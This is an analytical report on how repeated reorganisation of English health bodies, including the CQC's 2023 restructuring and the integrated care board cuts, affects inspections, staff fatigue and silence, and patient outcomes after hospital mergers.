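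The CQC had three chief inspectors, for hospitals, primary care and adult social care, who each ran their own teams. It replaced those teams with mixed local ones in a single operations directorate. According to *Review of CQC's single assessment framework and its implementation* (Richards, 2024), four network directors took over the work of 12 deputy chief inspectors, and each director became responsible for hospitals, GP practices and care homes across a large area. The chief inspectors moved to a separate directorate and no longer managed inspections.

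The CQC hoped mixed teams would see how services in an area fitted together. It promised providers that experts in their type of service would still assess them, but it could not always keep that promise. In *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission*, Dash (2024) found that inspectors had to work outside their specialism when a local team was short-staffed. A senior executive told her that a team visiting a mental health unit might have only one member who knew about mental health. The CQC had also divided the inspector's job in two, so that "assessors" wrote reports on places they had never visited. The CQC was already reversing that change when Richards reported.

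The restructuring also took away each hospital trust's own contact at the CQC, an inspector or manager who kept in touch between inspections. Staff told Richards that losing these "relationship owners" had made it harder to spot problems early. The commissioners at Stafford had lost similar contacts when their organisations merged.

The new single assessment framework for judging services was supposed to be simpler. It had 34 "quality statements" that could apply to any service from a dental practice to a teaching hospital, six categories of evidence and a scoring system. The CQC launched it in late 2023 after very little testing, and Richards found that the categories and scores were causing long delays in writing reports. Few of the executives Dash met could describe the framework. On average, an assessment covered about nine of the 34 statements, and the CQC then combined the results with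 ratings that could be several years old.

Gill (2025), in *Independent IT review*, reported that the CQC had spent £99 million on its new computer system by December 2024 and had signed off less than 30% of what it expected to receive. Staff had reported more than 15,000 problems to the IT service desk, and the team that registers new providers had gone back to the old system. Gill, an independent consultant, concluded that the failed reorganisation was the main cause of the project's problems, because designers were building software for processes that kept changing. He also found unrealistic deadlines, heavy reliance on contractors and too little testing with users. These are ordinary IT failings that could have damaged the project even in a stable organisation.

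Organisations representing providers had warned the CQC against attempting all three changes at once, and its own staff, unions and some executives had also objected. One senior executive told Dash that the combination was "bonkers". Providers had broadly supported the idea of a single framework when the CQC first consulted them, but the CQC had not yet written the framework.

### What happened to inspections

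Richards and Dash give slightly different totals, but both show a steep fall. Years run from April to March.

| Year | Inspections and assessments | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | About 15,800 (Dash) or more than 16,000 (Richards) | Last year before the pandemic |
| 2021–22 | 10,306 | New strategy |
| 2022–23 | 10,356 | Preparation for the new structure and framework |
| 2023–24 | About 6,700 (Dash) or 7,000 (Richards) | New structure, framework and computer system |

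Inspection numbers then fell further. *CQC inspection numbers*, an article by the law firm RWK Goodman, gives a count of 3,253 rated locations in CQC data for the calendar year 2024, or about 270 a month. Richards put the figure for that year much lower, at around 100 a month.

The first drop began in March 2020, when the CQC suspended routine inspections because of the pandemic and concentrated on services where it saw a risk to people's safety. The second, of about a third, came in 2023–24, well after England had lifted its restrictions. Dash attributed it partly to the launch of the new framework. Another likely cause is a shortage of inspectors that began before the restructuring. According to Richards, the number of inspectors and inspection managers fell considerably between 2020 and 2023 while administrative posts multiplied. He thought that pay below NHS levels and anger at the changes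 had almost certainly driven some people out.

Inspections also became less thorough. Between 2015 and 2019 about 90% were comprehensive, but in 2023 fewer than half were, and the rest covered only part of a service. By July 2024 the average rating was 3.9 years old, and the CQC estimated that it had never rated about 19% of the places it could inspect. One general hospital still had a rating from June 2014.

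Care homes and other services that had improved had to wait for the CQC to confirm it. Interviewees told Dash that some hospitals would not discharge patients to care homes with a poor rating, and that some councils would not give those homes contracts. The average time before the CQC re-inspected a service it had rated "requires improvement" rose from 142 days in 2015 to 360 in 2024. That increase spans nine years, so the restructuring cannot account for all of it. The registration backlog fits the timing of the restructuring better. The share of pending applications more than 10 weeks old rose from 22% at the end of 2022–23 to 54% a year later, although demand for registration had also grown.

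Some delays and errors affected people who might be in immediate danger. When the CQC is the first to hear that someone may be suffering abuse or neglect, it must refer the case to the local council. Dash found that changes made while developing the new system had left these referrals with too little information for councils to act on. Callers abandoned almost a third of safeguarding calls to the CQC before anyone answered. Neither review traced what happened to the people concerned.

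It is hard to say how much of this damage the new structure caused. Richards wrote that he could not easily separate its effects from those of the framework and the computer system. England has only one CQC, so researchers cannot compare it with a similar regulator that kept its structure. Most of the staff Richards met wanted the CQC to reverse the new structure first, and he agreed, though he was recommending a return to the arrangement under which he had been a chief inspector.

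The CQC's 2013 reorganisation went much better than its 2023 one. The regulator had started in 2009 with generalist inspectors. In 2013, after the Stafford scandal, it appointed the three chief inspectors and created specialist teams, while also introducing ratings and a new inspection method. By Richards's account, it then inspected and rated almost every service in little more than three years. A regulator can therefore change its structure and method together without halting inspections. The 2013 changes gave inspectors larger and more expert teams, whereas the 2023 changes broke up specialist teams and gave staff a computer system that did not work properly.

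### How far the CQC has recovered

The CQC accepted both reviews' main recommendations and reorganised again. By late 2025 it had four chief inspectors. It reported that it had moved its inspectors back into teams organised by type of service and, over the year, had cut a backlog of assessment reports stuck in its systems from about 500 to four.

The CQC's main target was to complete 9,000 assessments between April 2025 and September 2026, and it announced that it had passed that number ahead of the deadline. But the target was modest, at 500 a month, which RWK Goodman calculates is 38% of the 2019 rate. To help reach it, the CQC also planned a lighter "Return to Good" assessment for services it believed still deserved their good rating, as The Care Home Environment's *CQC to introduce 'Return to Good' assessments for care homes* reported in May 2026.

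Some of the urgent work is improving too. CQC staff are supposed to record an action and a risk review in 95% of the most serious safeguarding cases within one working day of receiving them. The CQC told MPs that staff did this in 82.1% of cases in November 2025 and 90.2% in January 2026. Many detained mental health patients are still waiting for second opinions on their treatment from independent doctors appointed by the CQC. A 2026 CQC board paper put the average waiting list at 1,437 requests. The oldest had waited six months, down from 12 in April 2024.

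Organisations outside the CQC are less positive. The Homecare Association (2026), which represents companies that care for people at home, analysed CQC data from May 2026 and concluded that assessment performance had deteriorated further since the previous September, but it credited the CQC with clearing its registration backlog. Its members need up-to-date ratings to win work, so it has an interest in calling for more inspections. Eichler (2026), in *Five thousand care homes uninspected for five years, analysis reveals*, reported that 5,429 of England's 13,475 registered care homes had gone without a full inspection from the end of February 2021 to March 2026. Those figures came from the head of a private inspection company.

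These accounts are compatible. Two years after the reviews, the CQC has restored its specialist structure and carries out more inspections than in 2024. It still does far fewer than before the pandemic, so ratings continue to age.

### Cutting the integrated care boards

The integrated care boards are still reorganising. The National Audit Office published *Restructuring of Integrated Care Boards* on 4 November 2026. NHS England has told the boards to cut their running costs by 43% from about £2 billion, saving £908 million a year. It estimates this will remove about 8,000 posts, around a third of the total. Some boards have merged and others share their management in "clusters", so the original 42 had become 25 boards or clusters by April 2026.

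The boards spent £582 million on redundancies in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office. NHS England expects their running costs to be about £1.4 billion in 2026–27, which is £200 million above the target but about £600 million below the old level. One year's reduction would roughly cover the redundancy bill, so the cuts look sound if only money is considered.

The National Audit Office's main concern was that boards were choosing which staff to lose while the government was still deciding what the boards were for. Officials tracked the savings closely, but the auditors found that they had less assurance about whether the boards would keep the skills and capacity they need. The auditors also reported early signs of problems in some areas that may leave councils with gaps to fill. One such gap would be in work on children's special needs, which Stuart Hoddinott says some boards cut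 entirely.

Quality monitoring is among the work at risk. When the cuts were announced, boards were told to keep their commissioning and core finance staff but to consider reducing "assurance" work, according to the King's Fund's *ICB cuts what does it mean*. That work includes making sure that organisations share information about people at risk of abuse. Yet Smyth (2026), in *Integrated Care Boards*, a written answer to Parliament, confirmed that the boards' statutory duties had not changed and said that their current focus was on making the savings.

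People who work with the boards describe the same distraction that Fulop's interviewees did. In November, HSJ (2025) reported that primary care leaders had complained that restructuring was holding back plans to bring health services together in each neighbourhood. Sarah Walter of the NHS Alliance told the Health and Social Care Committee that the changes had taken up a huge amount of management capacity and staff turnover had been very high. In evidence to MPs in October 2026, some pharmacists said that the reorganisation had not adequately protected the boards' functions (Bone, 2026, *'Rapid' ICB headcount reductions putting delivery at risk, College warns*).

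*Integrated Care in an Era of Continual Reform* (2026) argues from earlier English reforms that when managers leave, some of their work passes to clinical staff, who then have less time for patients.

Walter also told MPs that most boards welcomed a clearer role, and she denied that they were at breaking point. She added that the NHS had been losing commissioning skills for longer than the past year, so the present cuts did not start the decline. Boards that had merged or clustered also reported benefits to the auditors. Nobody has yet measured whether the boards are catching fewer problems in hospitals than before the cuts.

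### How much time is left between reorganisations

Hoddinott told the Health and Social Care Committee that the present cuts were the boards' third reorganisation since 2022, counting their creation. The boards began work in July 2022 and the government announced the cuts in March 2025, so the three reorganisations came 16 months apart on average. The psychiatrist Turner counted six in 15 years, or one every 30 months on average.

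Shorter gaps between reorganisations leave less undisturbed time. If each reorganisation delays progress by 18 months, the figure from the London mergers, the share of time left undisturbed is 1 − (18 ÷ months between reorganisations), or zero if the next one arrives within 18 months. The last column of the table instead uses the 30-month delay that Fulop found in some cases by the third year.

| Months between reorganisations | Undisturbed time if each costs 18 months | Undisturbed time if each costs 30 months |
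|---|---|---|
| 16 (care boards, 2022 to 2025) | None | None |
| 24 | 25% | None |
| 30 (Turner's count) | 40% | None |
| 48 (2002 to 2006) | 63% | 38% |
| 84 (2006 to 2013) | 79% | 64% |

When reorganisations come every 16 months, each one begins two months before the organisation has recovered from the last. Lengthening the gap from 24 months to 30 raises the share of time that is undisturbed from a quarter to two fifths, so even a short postponement can help a good deal when reorganisations are this frequent.

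The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that every reorganisation disrupts the same people equally, but some of those Turner counted may barely have affected his ward. It also assumes a fixed setback of 18 months, a figure that comes from hospital and other trust mergers and may not apply to a commissioner, a regulator or a company. A small change that leaves teams and their managers in place might cause a much shorter setback, as it did at the London mental health trust. The CQC's restructuring seems to have caused a longer one, since the regulator was still working well below its 2019 rate three years later.

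## How repeated change wears down staff

Wear on staff is harder to see than the delays in opening services after the London mergers. An inspector who has been through three reorganisations in four years may still make every visit, but she may have less energy to pursue a detail that does not fit and be less willing to have the argument it would start. If enough of her colleagues feel the same way, a regulator can complete its restructuring on time, with every post filled, and still miss problems that the same people would once have caught.

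### What change fatigue is

*A Concept Analysis of Change Fatigue Among Nurses* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 papers to find out what writers mean by "change fatigue". It identifies four features: constant change at work, exhaustion, a loss of influence over what happens, and passive acceptance of each new change. The review included papers of any quality, and about a third were opinion pieces and similar texts, so its definition mainly reflects how people use the term.

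Cao and colleagues illustrate change fatigue with invented nurses. Mrs X has to track the movements of patients' relatives twice a day during the pandemic, while a badly introduced research project makes her assess every new patient twice. She becomes exhausted and irritable, and doubts the changes have any point. Mrs Z also goes through many changes, including a new staffing structure, but her unit has prepared for them and experienced colleagues help her. She finds the work fulfilling. On this definition, a large number of changes is necessary for change fatigue but does not always produce it.

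Exhaustion is also central to burnout, but burnout and change fatigue tend to have different causes. Cao and colleagues trace change fatigue mainly to the uncertainty and pressure of organisational change, whereas a nurse can burn out from night shifts and dying patients on a ward where nothing has changed for years. EDUCAUSE Review's *Identifying Change Fatigue in Teams* (2025) instead separates the two by scale, with burnout typically affecting one person and change fatigue a whole team or organisation. That distinction fits the research less well, because most researchers measure change fatigue one person at a time. In practice a tired nurse may have both and be unable to say how much each contributes to her tiredness.

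Managers often confuse change fatigue with resistance. In *Nurses Amidst Change*, McMillan and Perron (2013) objected that most writers had treated the two as the same thing. McMillan, a Canadian children's nurse, developed the distinction in her doctoral thesis, *A critical organizational analysis of frontline nurses’ experience* (2018). Nurses who resist a change ask critical questions, deny that it is needed or roll their eyes in meetings, and their managers notice and usually try to stop them. Nurses with change fatigue withdraw instead, and nobody has to respond to them. McMillan adds that a little resistance can be useful because it makes people think harder about a plan, but she found nothing in the literature suggesting that fatigue has any benefit.

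Cynicism could be a sign of either resistance or change fatigue. McMillan lists cynical remarks among the signs of resistance, while EDUCAUSE Review attributes cynicism to constant exhaustion and a feeling that there is no way out. A manager who hears a sarcastic comment about the latest restructuring therefore cannot tell from the comment alone whether the speaker wants to stop the restructuring or has given up.

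### How researchers measure it

A common measure is the Change Fatigue Scale, which the American management researchers Bernerth, Walker and Harris published in 2011. Employees rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 6 to 42. *The Mediating Role of Organizational Silence in the Relationship Between Change Fatigue* (You, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a Chinese version with nurses and gives one example statement, that the organisation "has introduced too many change measures". A student course page, *Recognizing and Measuring Change Fatigue*, reproduces the other statements, including that the employee is tired of all the changes and would like a period of stability before the next one.

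The scale's developers tested it at an American manufacturer that had made several organisational changes in three years. Employees with higher scores were more exhausted, and those who were more exhausted were less committed to the company and more inclined to leave. The developers could not show which came first. They called for researchers to measure fatigue at an organisation's first change and again at each later one, but in the nurse surveys of the past two years, researchers still questioned each person only once.

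The wording of the scale is a further problem, because only one of the six statements mentions being tired and most ask in some form whether there is too much change. People who work in places with a lot of change are likely to agree with those statements whether or not they are exhausted. *Mapping the nomological network of change fatigue* reports that participants from organisations with more change had more change fatigue, but the wording may account for part of that result. It also reports that people with high scores had more burnout and a stronger wish to leave. That finding is less open to this objection, but both findings rely on what people said about themselves in a single survey.

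Rafferty and Griffin (2006), in *Perceptions of organizational change*, distinguish how often change happens, how much it affects people's work, and how well managers have planned it. In their model, employees use all three to judge how uncertain their future is, and uncertainty makes them less satisfied and more likely to think of leaving. They asked people about change a month before asking about their attitudes to work, so that one bad day could not affect both sets of answers, although a lasting grievance still could. *The dimensions and effects of excessive change* proposes a similar measure for health-care staff, but replaces planning with the extent of change.

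Planning belongs in the measure for the NHS because English reorganisations have tended to be hurried as well as frequent, as critics complained in 2001 and again in 2010. If NHS staff are worn out, haste may be as much to blame as repetition, and researchers can't separate the two using a survey that asks only how many changes people have lived through.

### What recent surveys of nurses found

Most recent studies of change fatigue in health care are about nurses, and many come from China. *Latent profile analysis of change fatigue among clinical nurses*, from May 2026, sorted nurses by their answers into groups with low (24%), moderate (47%) and high (29%) change fatigue. The evidence on age and experience is mixed. The low group consisted mostly of newcomers who had seen little organisational change and tended to find it energising, which would make sense if fatigue builds up over a career.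 But Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which younger nurses were more fatigued.

You et al. surveyed 1,067 nurses at five public hospitals in Ningxia, north-west China, in spring 2025. Their average change fatigue score was 25.4 out of 42, just above the neutral midpoint of 24. The average nurse therefore agreed slightly that there was too much change, although only 26% reported continuous or frequent change.

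The kind of change also matters. Among the nurses who reported frequent change, 87% mentioned new ways of organising nursing care, 86% mentioned upgraded information systems and 67% had seen staff reassigned to different jobs. McMillan's list from her hospital includes new infusion pumps, electronic records and medication dispensers. These changes affect daily work at the bedside, whereas a ward nurse may barely notice when the government merges two commissioners. The people who have to reapply for their jobs in a merger are managers and quality leads, whom the nurse surveys do not cover.

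*Nurses' experiences of change fatigue during healthcare reforms*, a July 2026 interview study, found that every nurse who took part described some change fatigue. Physical and mental exhaustion tended to come first, followed by disappointment. The nurses were recalling past feelings, so this order may be unreliable. If it is right, a manager who waits for complaints will learn of the problem after staff are already exhausted.

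### Whether repetition adds to the harm

Any large reorganisation is unsettling, but the case against frequent reorganisation depends on staff not having time to recover from one before the next begins. *Change Fatigue, Job Crafting and Associated Factors Among Nurses*, published in March 2026, describes a "saturation effect", in which people still adapting to one change have to start on another and the strain accumulates.

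A University of Antwerp study, *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2019), compares the reform histories of 34 public bodies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, with their rates of staff absence between 2012 and 2016. The reforms included mergers, splits, new tasks and changes of legal status. Absence rose disproportionately in bodies that had gone through intense series of reforms. *Repetitive reform*, a later summary for a general audience by Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues, adds that the injury seemed to increase when reforms came in quick succession.

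Absence records are better evidence than a questionnaire about mood because they do not depend on what employees choose to tell a researcher. The records Wynen and colleagues used also cover several years. But they do not show why people were away. *Repetitive reform* describes the increase as significant without giving its size, and a statistically significant increase can be too small to matter to anyone running a service. Ministers also tend to reorganise bodies that are already in trouble, which may have high absence for reasons unrelated to their structure. With 34 bodies, it is difficult to rule this out.

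*Legacies of the past* (Kleizen, 2020), a doctoral thesis on repeated reform, describes research by Grunberg and colleagues, who followed an organisation through several changes. One year after things had calmed down, well-being had partly recovered, but most measures were still somewhat below their old level. If NHS staff recover at a similar pace, people at integrated care boards, where reorganisations have come 16 months apart on average, would usually have begun the next one before fully recovering from the last.

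Some people may do well amid constant change. The Center for Creative Leadership's *Cumulative Cost of Change* (2015) notes that employees' reactions range from active resistance to enthusiasm, and asks whether researchers have focused so much on the damage change does that they have overlooked the people it energises. The newcomers in the May 2026 nurse survey who found change energising are an example. An average can hide such differences, so a modest rise in absence across an organisation might mean that most staff are coping and a few are very ill.

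### Why tired staff go quiet

McMillan argues that nurses stop objecting once they have tried to take part in changes and found it futile. Their managers may then mistake silence for agreement, or even for readiness to take on more, and introduce more changes, which tire the nurses further. Her evidence comes from interviews with 14 nurses at one children's hospital in Ontario. She was partly looking for change fatigue, having felt overwhelmed by change in her own nursing job. The interviews are good evidence that some nurses experience change this way, but they cannot show how many do.

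A survey by You and colleagues measured the connection on a larger scale. Nurses completed the Change Fatigue Scale and a questionnaire on how often they kept concerns or suggestions to themselves. The correlation between the two was 0.44, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in change fatigue could account for about a fifth of the differences in silence. The correlation was almost the same for silence out of resignation (0.43) as for silence out of fear (0.40), so we can't tell from the survey which matters more. Nurses' average engagement with their work was high, at about 45 out of 54, and although it was lower among the more fatigued, they had not simply stopped caring.

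The 0.44 warrants caution. Nursing managers helped circulate the questionnaire over a messaging app, and nurses chose whether to answer. You et al. warn that tired and silent nurses may have been more likely to respond, which could have inflated the figure. Bad management could also explain both the silence and the fatigue. A nurse whose superiors never listen to her might keep quiet and resent every change they introduce. In that case, fewer changes would not make her speak up.

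Better evidence about reorganisation itself comes from Norway. Kleizen combined 2006 and 2016 surveys of 1,077 civil servants in 41 state agencies with a database of every structural reform each agency had gone through. Because the number of reforms came from official records, it did not depend on how stressed the respondents were. Two questions measured defensive silence, which means withholding information for fear of the consequences. Respondents said how often in the past year they had failed to raise a problem because they expected a dispute, and how often they had put proposals aside because of controversy.

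Answers ran from 1 (very often) to 5 (never) and averaged 3.9, so the typical civil servant did not stay silent often. Each additional reform in an agency's history was associated with a score 0.04 points lower, meaning slightly more silence, after Kleizen controlled for age, job, the agency's function and several other differences. He describes this as a 4% increase in silence per reform, but 0.04 is about 1% of the average score. Five extra reforms would lower the score by 0.2 points. Agency and survey year together accounted for about 7% of the variation in silence, and the rest came from differences between individuals.

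Kleizen also ran the calculation with much more weight on recent reforms than on old ones. A new reform was then associated with a larger drop, of 0.18 points, but that estimate was much less certain. Both calculations assume that the effects of reforms add up, so they cannot show whether an agency's fifth reform does more harm than its first. They also cannot rule out that agencies where people were already afraid to speak performed badly and so were reformed more often. From these numbers, I think the effect on silence is probably real but small.

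Kleizen explains the result with threat-rigidity theory, which describes how organisations respond to threats. Senior managers who are unsure of the future restrict decisions to a small group and tighten the rules. Their staff take fewer risks and look to superiors for cues about what is safe to say. Kleizen had no data on whether the Norwegian agencies had become more centralised or rule-bound, so this part of the explanation is untested. He points out that Norwegian workplaces are comparatively tolerant of dissent, which makes them an unlikely place to find the effect. It might be larger in a more hierarchical service.

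### From silence to missed hazards

People can die when staff keep quiet about a danger. Kleizen gives the example of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after insulating foam had struck its wing. NASA engineers had long known that foam strikes could be dangerous, but earlier flights had survived them, managers had stopped worrying, and the engineers grew reluctant to contradict their superiors. Kleizen does not attribute their silence to reorganisation.

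For health care, researchers have measured some steps between repeated change and a missed hazard, but not all of them.

| Step | Main evidence | Measured in health care? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent change leads to fatigue | Nurse surveys and interviews | Yes, from nurses' own accounts |
| Fatigue leads to silence | You and colleagues | Yes, in one survey at five Chinese hospitals |
| Repeated reorganisation leads to silence | Kleizen | Not specifically; Norwegian state agencies |
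| Repeated reorganisation leads to absence | Wynen and colleagues | Not specifically; Flemish public bodies |
| Fatigue leads to departures | Studies cited by Cao and colleagues | Yes, but mainly as a wish to leave |
| Silence and departures lead to fewer reported hazards | Individual cases and reasoning | Largely inferred |

You et al. cite earlier work suggesting that a culture of silence discourages nurses from reporting errors, but they did not count errors or reports themselves. If tired staff stop filling in incident forms, recorded incidents fall, and a board that looks only at the total may conclude that the hospital has become safer. Researchers would need a separate count of what went wrong, for instance from patients' notes, to tell whether fewer reports meant fewer incidents.

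Some evidence covers actual resignations as well as intentions to leave. In *Why Do Employees’ Perceptions of their Organization's Change History Matter?*, Rafferty and Restubog collected data at three points and linked employees' views of how their organisation had handled past changes to their later decisions to resign. People with bad memories of earlier changes were more likely to see a new one as a threat and to feel that their employer had not met its obligations to them. Such departures would add to the kind of loss of organisational memory seen at Stafford.

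Repeated reorganisation may make inspectors more wary of embarrassing ministers, an effect that has little to do with tiredness. Kleizen also found that staff of repeatedly reformed agencies gave more weight to signals from politicians, and that senior managers in such agencies felt less free to set their own policy. He suggests this could matter for bodies meant to be independent, such as supervisory agencies. An inspector who has seen ministers abolish two predecessors of her organisation has reason to hesitate before publishing a finding that would embarrass them. Kleizen did not study inspection reports, so it is still unclear whether inspectors actually soften their findings.

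### Morale during the present reorganisation

The current English reorganisation most affects staff at the Department of Health and Social Care, NHS England and the integrated care boards. Stuart Hoddinott told the Health and Social Care Committee in May 2026 that the department had the largest fall in staff engagement of any in Whitehall between 2024 and 2025. He said that staff views of leadership and of how change was handled also dropped sharply in the civil service survey, and that the integrated care boards had very large falls in morale in the NHS staff survey.

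Hoddinott gave the direction of these changes but no scores. He also acknowledged that engagement had risen more in the department than in any other the year before, so some of the fall may have been a return to its usual level. Still, the fall coincided with the announcement that half the jobs would go, and morale also fell among board staff facing similar cuts, so the reorganisation probably contributed. The surveys cannot separate weariness with repeated change from fear of losing one's job, which a first reorganisation would also cause.

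Morale in the department seemed to improve somewhat in early 2026, though Hoddinott stressed that he was relying on conversations, not survey data. The government had by then published a timetable for abolishing NHS England. One person told him that staff had faced "endless uncertainty" and now at least had some idea that it would end. This fits Rafferty and Griffin's view that planning affects how people experience a change. Some of the unhappiest staff may also have left by then, which would raise average morale even if nobody who stayed was happier.

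Research on a company merger supports the idea that information helps. Rafferty and Restubog, in *The Impact of Change Process and Context on Change Reactions and Turnover*, followed employees over time and found that those who attended more information sessions became less anxious. Those who thought the information was good were also less anxious, and more committed to the merger. But calmer employees may have been more willing to attend. Kleizen's interviews with 15 senior managers in Belgian public bodies suggest that involvement also helps. The managers were frustrated by changes that politicians had imposed, but viewed changes they had helped start more positively.

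Good communication can only help so much when the people in charge have not decided what to do. Staff at the integrated care boards were deciding whether to leave while the government was still revising the list of functions. The committee's chair, Layla Moran, said she kept hearing of very good people who had chosen redundancy, and Hoddinott saw a tendency to let anyone who was willing leave. Sarah Walter said the NHS Alliance was not tracking who left. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether the boards are losing the people who were most likely to raise the alarm.

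## Whether reorganisation measurably harms patients

If reorganisation causes warnings to be lost, delays safety work and makes staff less willing to speak up, it should harm some patients, and hospital records ought to contain signs of that harm. Researchers have looked for these signs mainly after hospital mergers, because the time and place of a merger are known and hospitals record deaths. Most have found no clear change in death rates. Several have found that care got worse in other ways, while one large reorganisation of stroke care, in London, saved lives.

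### Separating a merger from its causes

If deaths at a hospital rise after a merger, the merger may not be the cause. Officials often merge a hospital because it is already in trouble, so its care might have kept getting worse anyway. A merger can also appear to help when it didn't, because a hospital that merges after an exceptionally bad year will probably have a better one next, whoever runs it. English hospitals often merge partly to save money, so they may lose beds and nurses at the same time as they gain new managers, and either change could hurt patients.

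Researchers usually estimate the effect of a hospital merger with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the merged hospitals changed, then subtract how much similar unmerged hospitals changed over the same years.

| Deaths per 1,000 emergency patients | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged hospitals | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Unmerged hospitals | 90 | 80 | −10 |
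| Difference-in-differences | | | −5 − (−10) = +5 |

Deaths fell at the merged hospitals, but only half as much as elsewhere, leaving them with 5 more deaths per 1,000 patients than if they had kept pace. The fall alone could make the mergers look successful. Comparing the two groups only after the mergers would exaggerate the harm, because the merged hospitals had 10 more deaths per 1,000 patients than the others before merging, and 15 more afterwards.

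The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without a merger. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand. If the merged hospitals were already falling behind, the merger may not have caused any of the extra 5 deaths.

### English hospital mergers

In *Can governments do it better?* (2012), Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper applied a version of this method to a wave of mergers that began after the 1997 election. England had about 223 general hospitals in 1997, and 112 of them had merged by 2006, most by 2002. In around half the mergers, at least one partner had a large deficit. The economists compared each merging hospital with the three most similar hospitals that never merged, judging similarity mainly by size, finances, and the wages and health of local people.

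The comparison is more convincing because politics affected which hospitals merged. English voters dislike losing a hospital, and a politician with a small majority has more reason to fight a closure than one with a safe seat. On average, about 8% of the constituencies around merged hospitals were marginal, compared with 16% around the rest. One hospital could therefore be merged and a similar one left alone for reasons unrelated to the quality of their care. This makes the study closer to an experiment than most studies of reorganisation, although the hospitals may still have differed in ways the economists could not measure, such as the quality of their managers.

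Four years after the mergers, the merged hospitals had about 11% fewer beds, staff and admissions than expected from matched hospitals. Their finances were nearly £3 million worse, and the share of spending on agency staff had risen by about a third. The proportion of patients waiting more than 180 days for planned treatment was 3.2 percentage points higher. In areas with few competing hospitals, mergers reduced planned admissions less, and long waits also grew less. Lost capacity therefore probably explains the waits better than confusion among managers does.

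Death rates after a hip fracture hardly changed, but deaths among stroke patients were about 7% higher than expected in the second year after the merger and 6% higher in the third. Before the mergers, about 28% of stroke patients at these hospitals died, so a 7% rise means roughly two more deaths for every 100 patients. Readmissions after a stroke also rose, but they had already gone up by about 13% in the year before officials approved the merger. The merger itself could not have caused that early rise, though preparations for it might have.

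Gaynor and colleagues describe deaths after heart attacks as relatively stable, but they estimated that these deaths were about 12% above the expected level in the first year of joint operation. By the fourth year the gap had disappeared. Temporary disruption would produce that pattern, but chance could too, because the sample contained only about 40 mergers and the economists tested seven clinical measures across several years. A few bad results would be likely even if mergers were harmless. I would treat the stroke deaths as a warning sign and put more weight on the finding that clinical care did not improve, since better care was one of the reasons officials gave for merging.

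### Changes of ownership in the United States and Germany

Larger studies come from the United States, where one private hospital group often buys another. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 hospitals acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that kept their owners, using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65.

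By the third year, patients' ratings of their care had fallen enough to move a typical hospital from the 50th percentile to the 41st. About 650 in every 10,000 patients would normally die within 30 days of admission, and that number barely changed. The best estimate was 3 fewer deaths, and the data were compatible with anything from 20 fewer to 14 more. If acquisitions raised the average death rate at these hospitals, the increase was probably small.

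The acquired hospitals also got better at giving recommended treatments, but almost all of that improvement came before the acquisitions. Without the check on earlier trends, it might have looked like an effect of the change in ownership.

It is less clear that reorganisation caused the fall in patients' ratings. Beaulieu and colleagues point out that the disruption from combining two hospitals should be temporary, whereas ratings kept falling for four years. The decline was concentrated among hospitals whose buyers already had poor ratings, so bad management may have spread from the buyer to its new hospital.

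*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 similar ones. After the purchases, harms that patients suffer while in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25%, or about 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes doctors place in large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals were inserting fewer lines.

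A private equity purchase differs from a reorganisation in ways that matter for safety. The hospital typically takes on debt as part of the deal, and the firm often sells it again within three to seven years. Earlier research had also linked these purchases to reduced staffing, and a ward with fewer nurses could have more falls even if every team and reporting line stayed the same. An NHS reorganisation can also cut staff, but it does not involve an investor putting the hospital into debt and reselling it.

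The study by Kannan and colleagues is more useful here as a guide to what researchers should measure, because counting only deaths would have missed the extra infections and falls. Deaths within 30 days of discharge did not change relative to the comparison hospitals. Deaths inside the hospital fell slightly, probably because the acquired hospitals admitted somewhat younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere.

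The newest study, *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026), compared 125 German hospitals that changed owners between 2012 and 2016 with 821 that did not. It found a clear benefit for heart attack patients, whose 30-day death rate fell by 1.24 percentage points more at the acquired hospitals, from a starting level of about 13%. The apparent improvement for stroke patients was small enough to be due to chance.

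Bayindir and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to investment. German hospitals receive fixed prices for treatment, so a struggling one cannot charge more to pay for new equipment, but a richer owner can supply the money. The share of acquired hospitals with a catheter laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked heart arteries, rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the others. These new laboratories cannot explain the whole improvement. To lower the average death rate by 1.24 points, they would have had to cut it by about 19 points at each hospital that gained one, which is impossible because only 13% of patients were dying. Other changes must have contributed, perhaps including the extra nurses that acquired hospitals had for the first two years. The researchers did not know why each hospital was acquired, so they could not rule out that buyers chose hospitals that were about to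 improve.

They suggest that stroke patients gained less because stroke care depends on several specialists working together quickly, which is harder during an upheaval. The English results fit that explanation, since mergers in England looked most harmful for stroke patients.

### How a merger creates risks at the bedside

*The risks to patient safety from health system expansions* (Haas, Gawande and Reynolds, 2018) addresses what goes wrong on a ward, which none of the studies above shows. It is a commentary funded by a research grant from the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals. Some of the hospitals' chief surgeons were uneasy about taking on colleagues elsewhere whose ways of working they did not know. The team met with hospital leaders and conducted more than 70 interviews.

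Haas, an obstetrician, described three sources of danger in a PSNet interview, *In Conversation With… Susan Haas, MD, MSc* (2019). The first is unfamiliar equipment and systems, because merged organisations often standardise drugs, devices and test reports to save money. The second is a change in patients, such as when managers move all births to a site that has never handled so many. The third, and most common, is sending doctors to work part-time in a hospital they do not know.

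Haas once sent a doctor to another hospital after its staff assured her that nobody there would look after more than three women in active labour at once. On the second day on call, the doctor delivered 11 babies alone in 24 hours. A backup doctor's name was on the wall, but staff did not usually call. The hospital's written rule was sound, but only someone who had worked there would have known that people ignored it.

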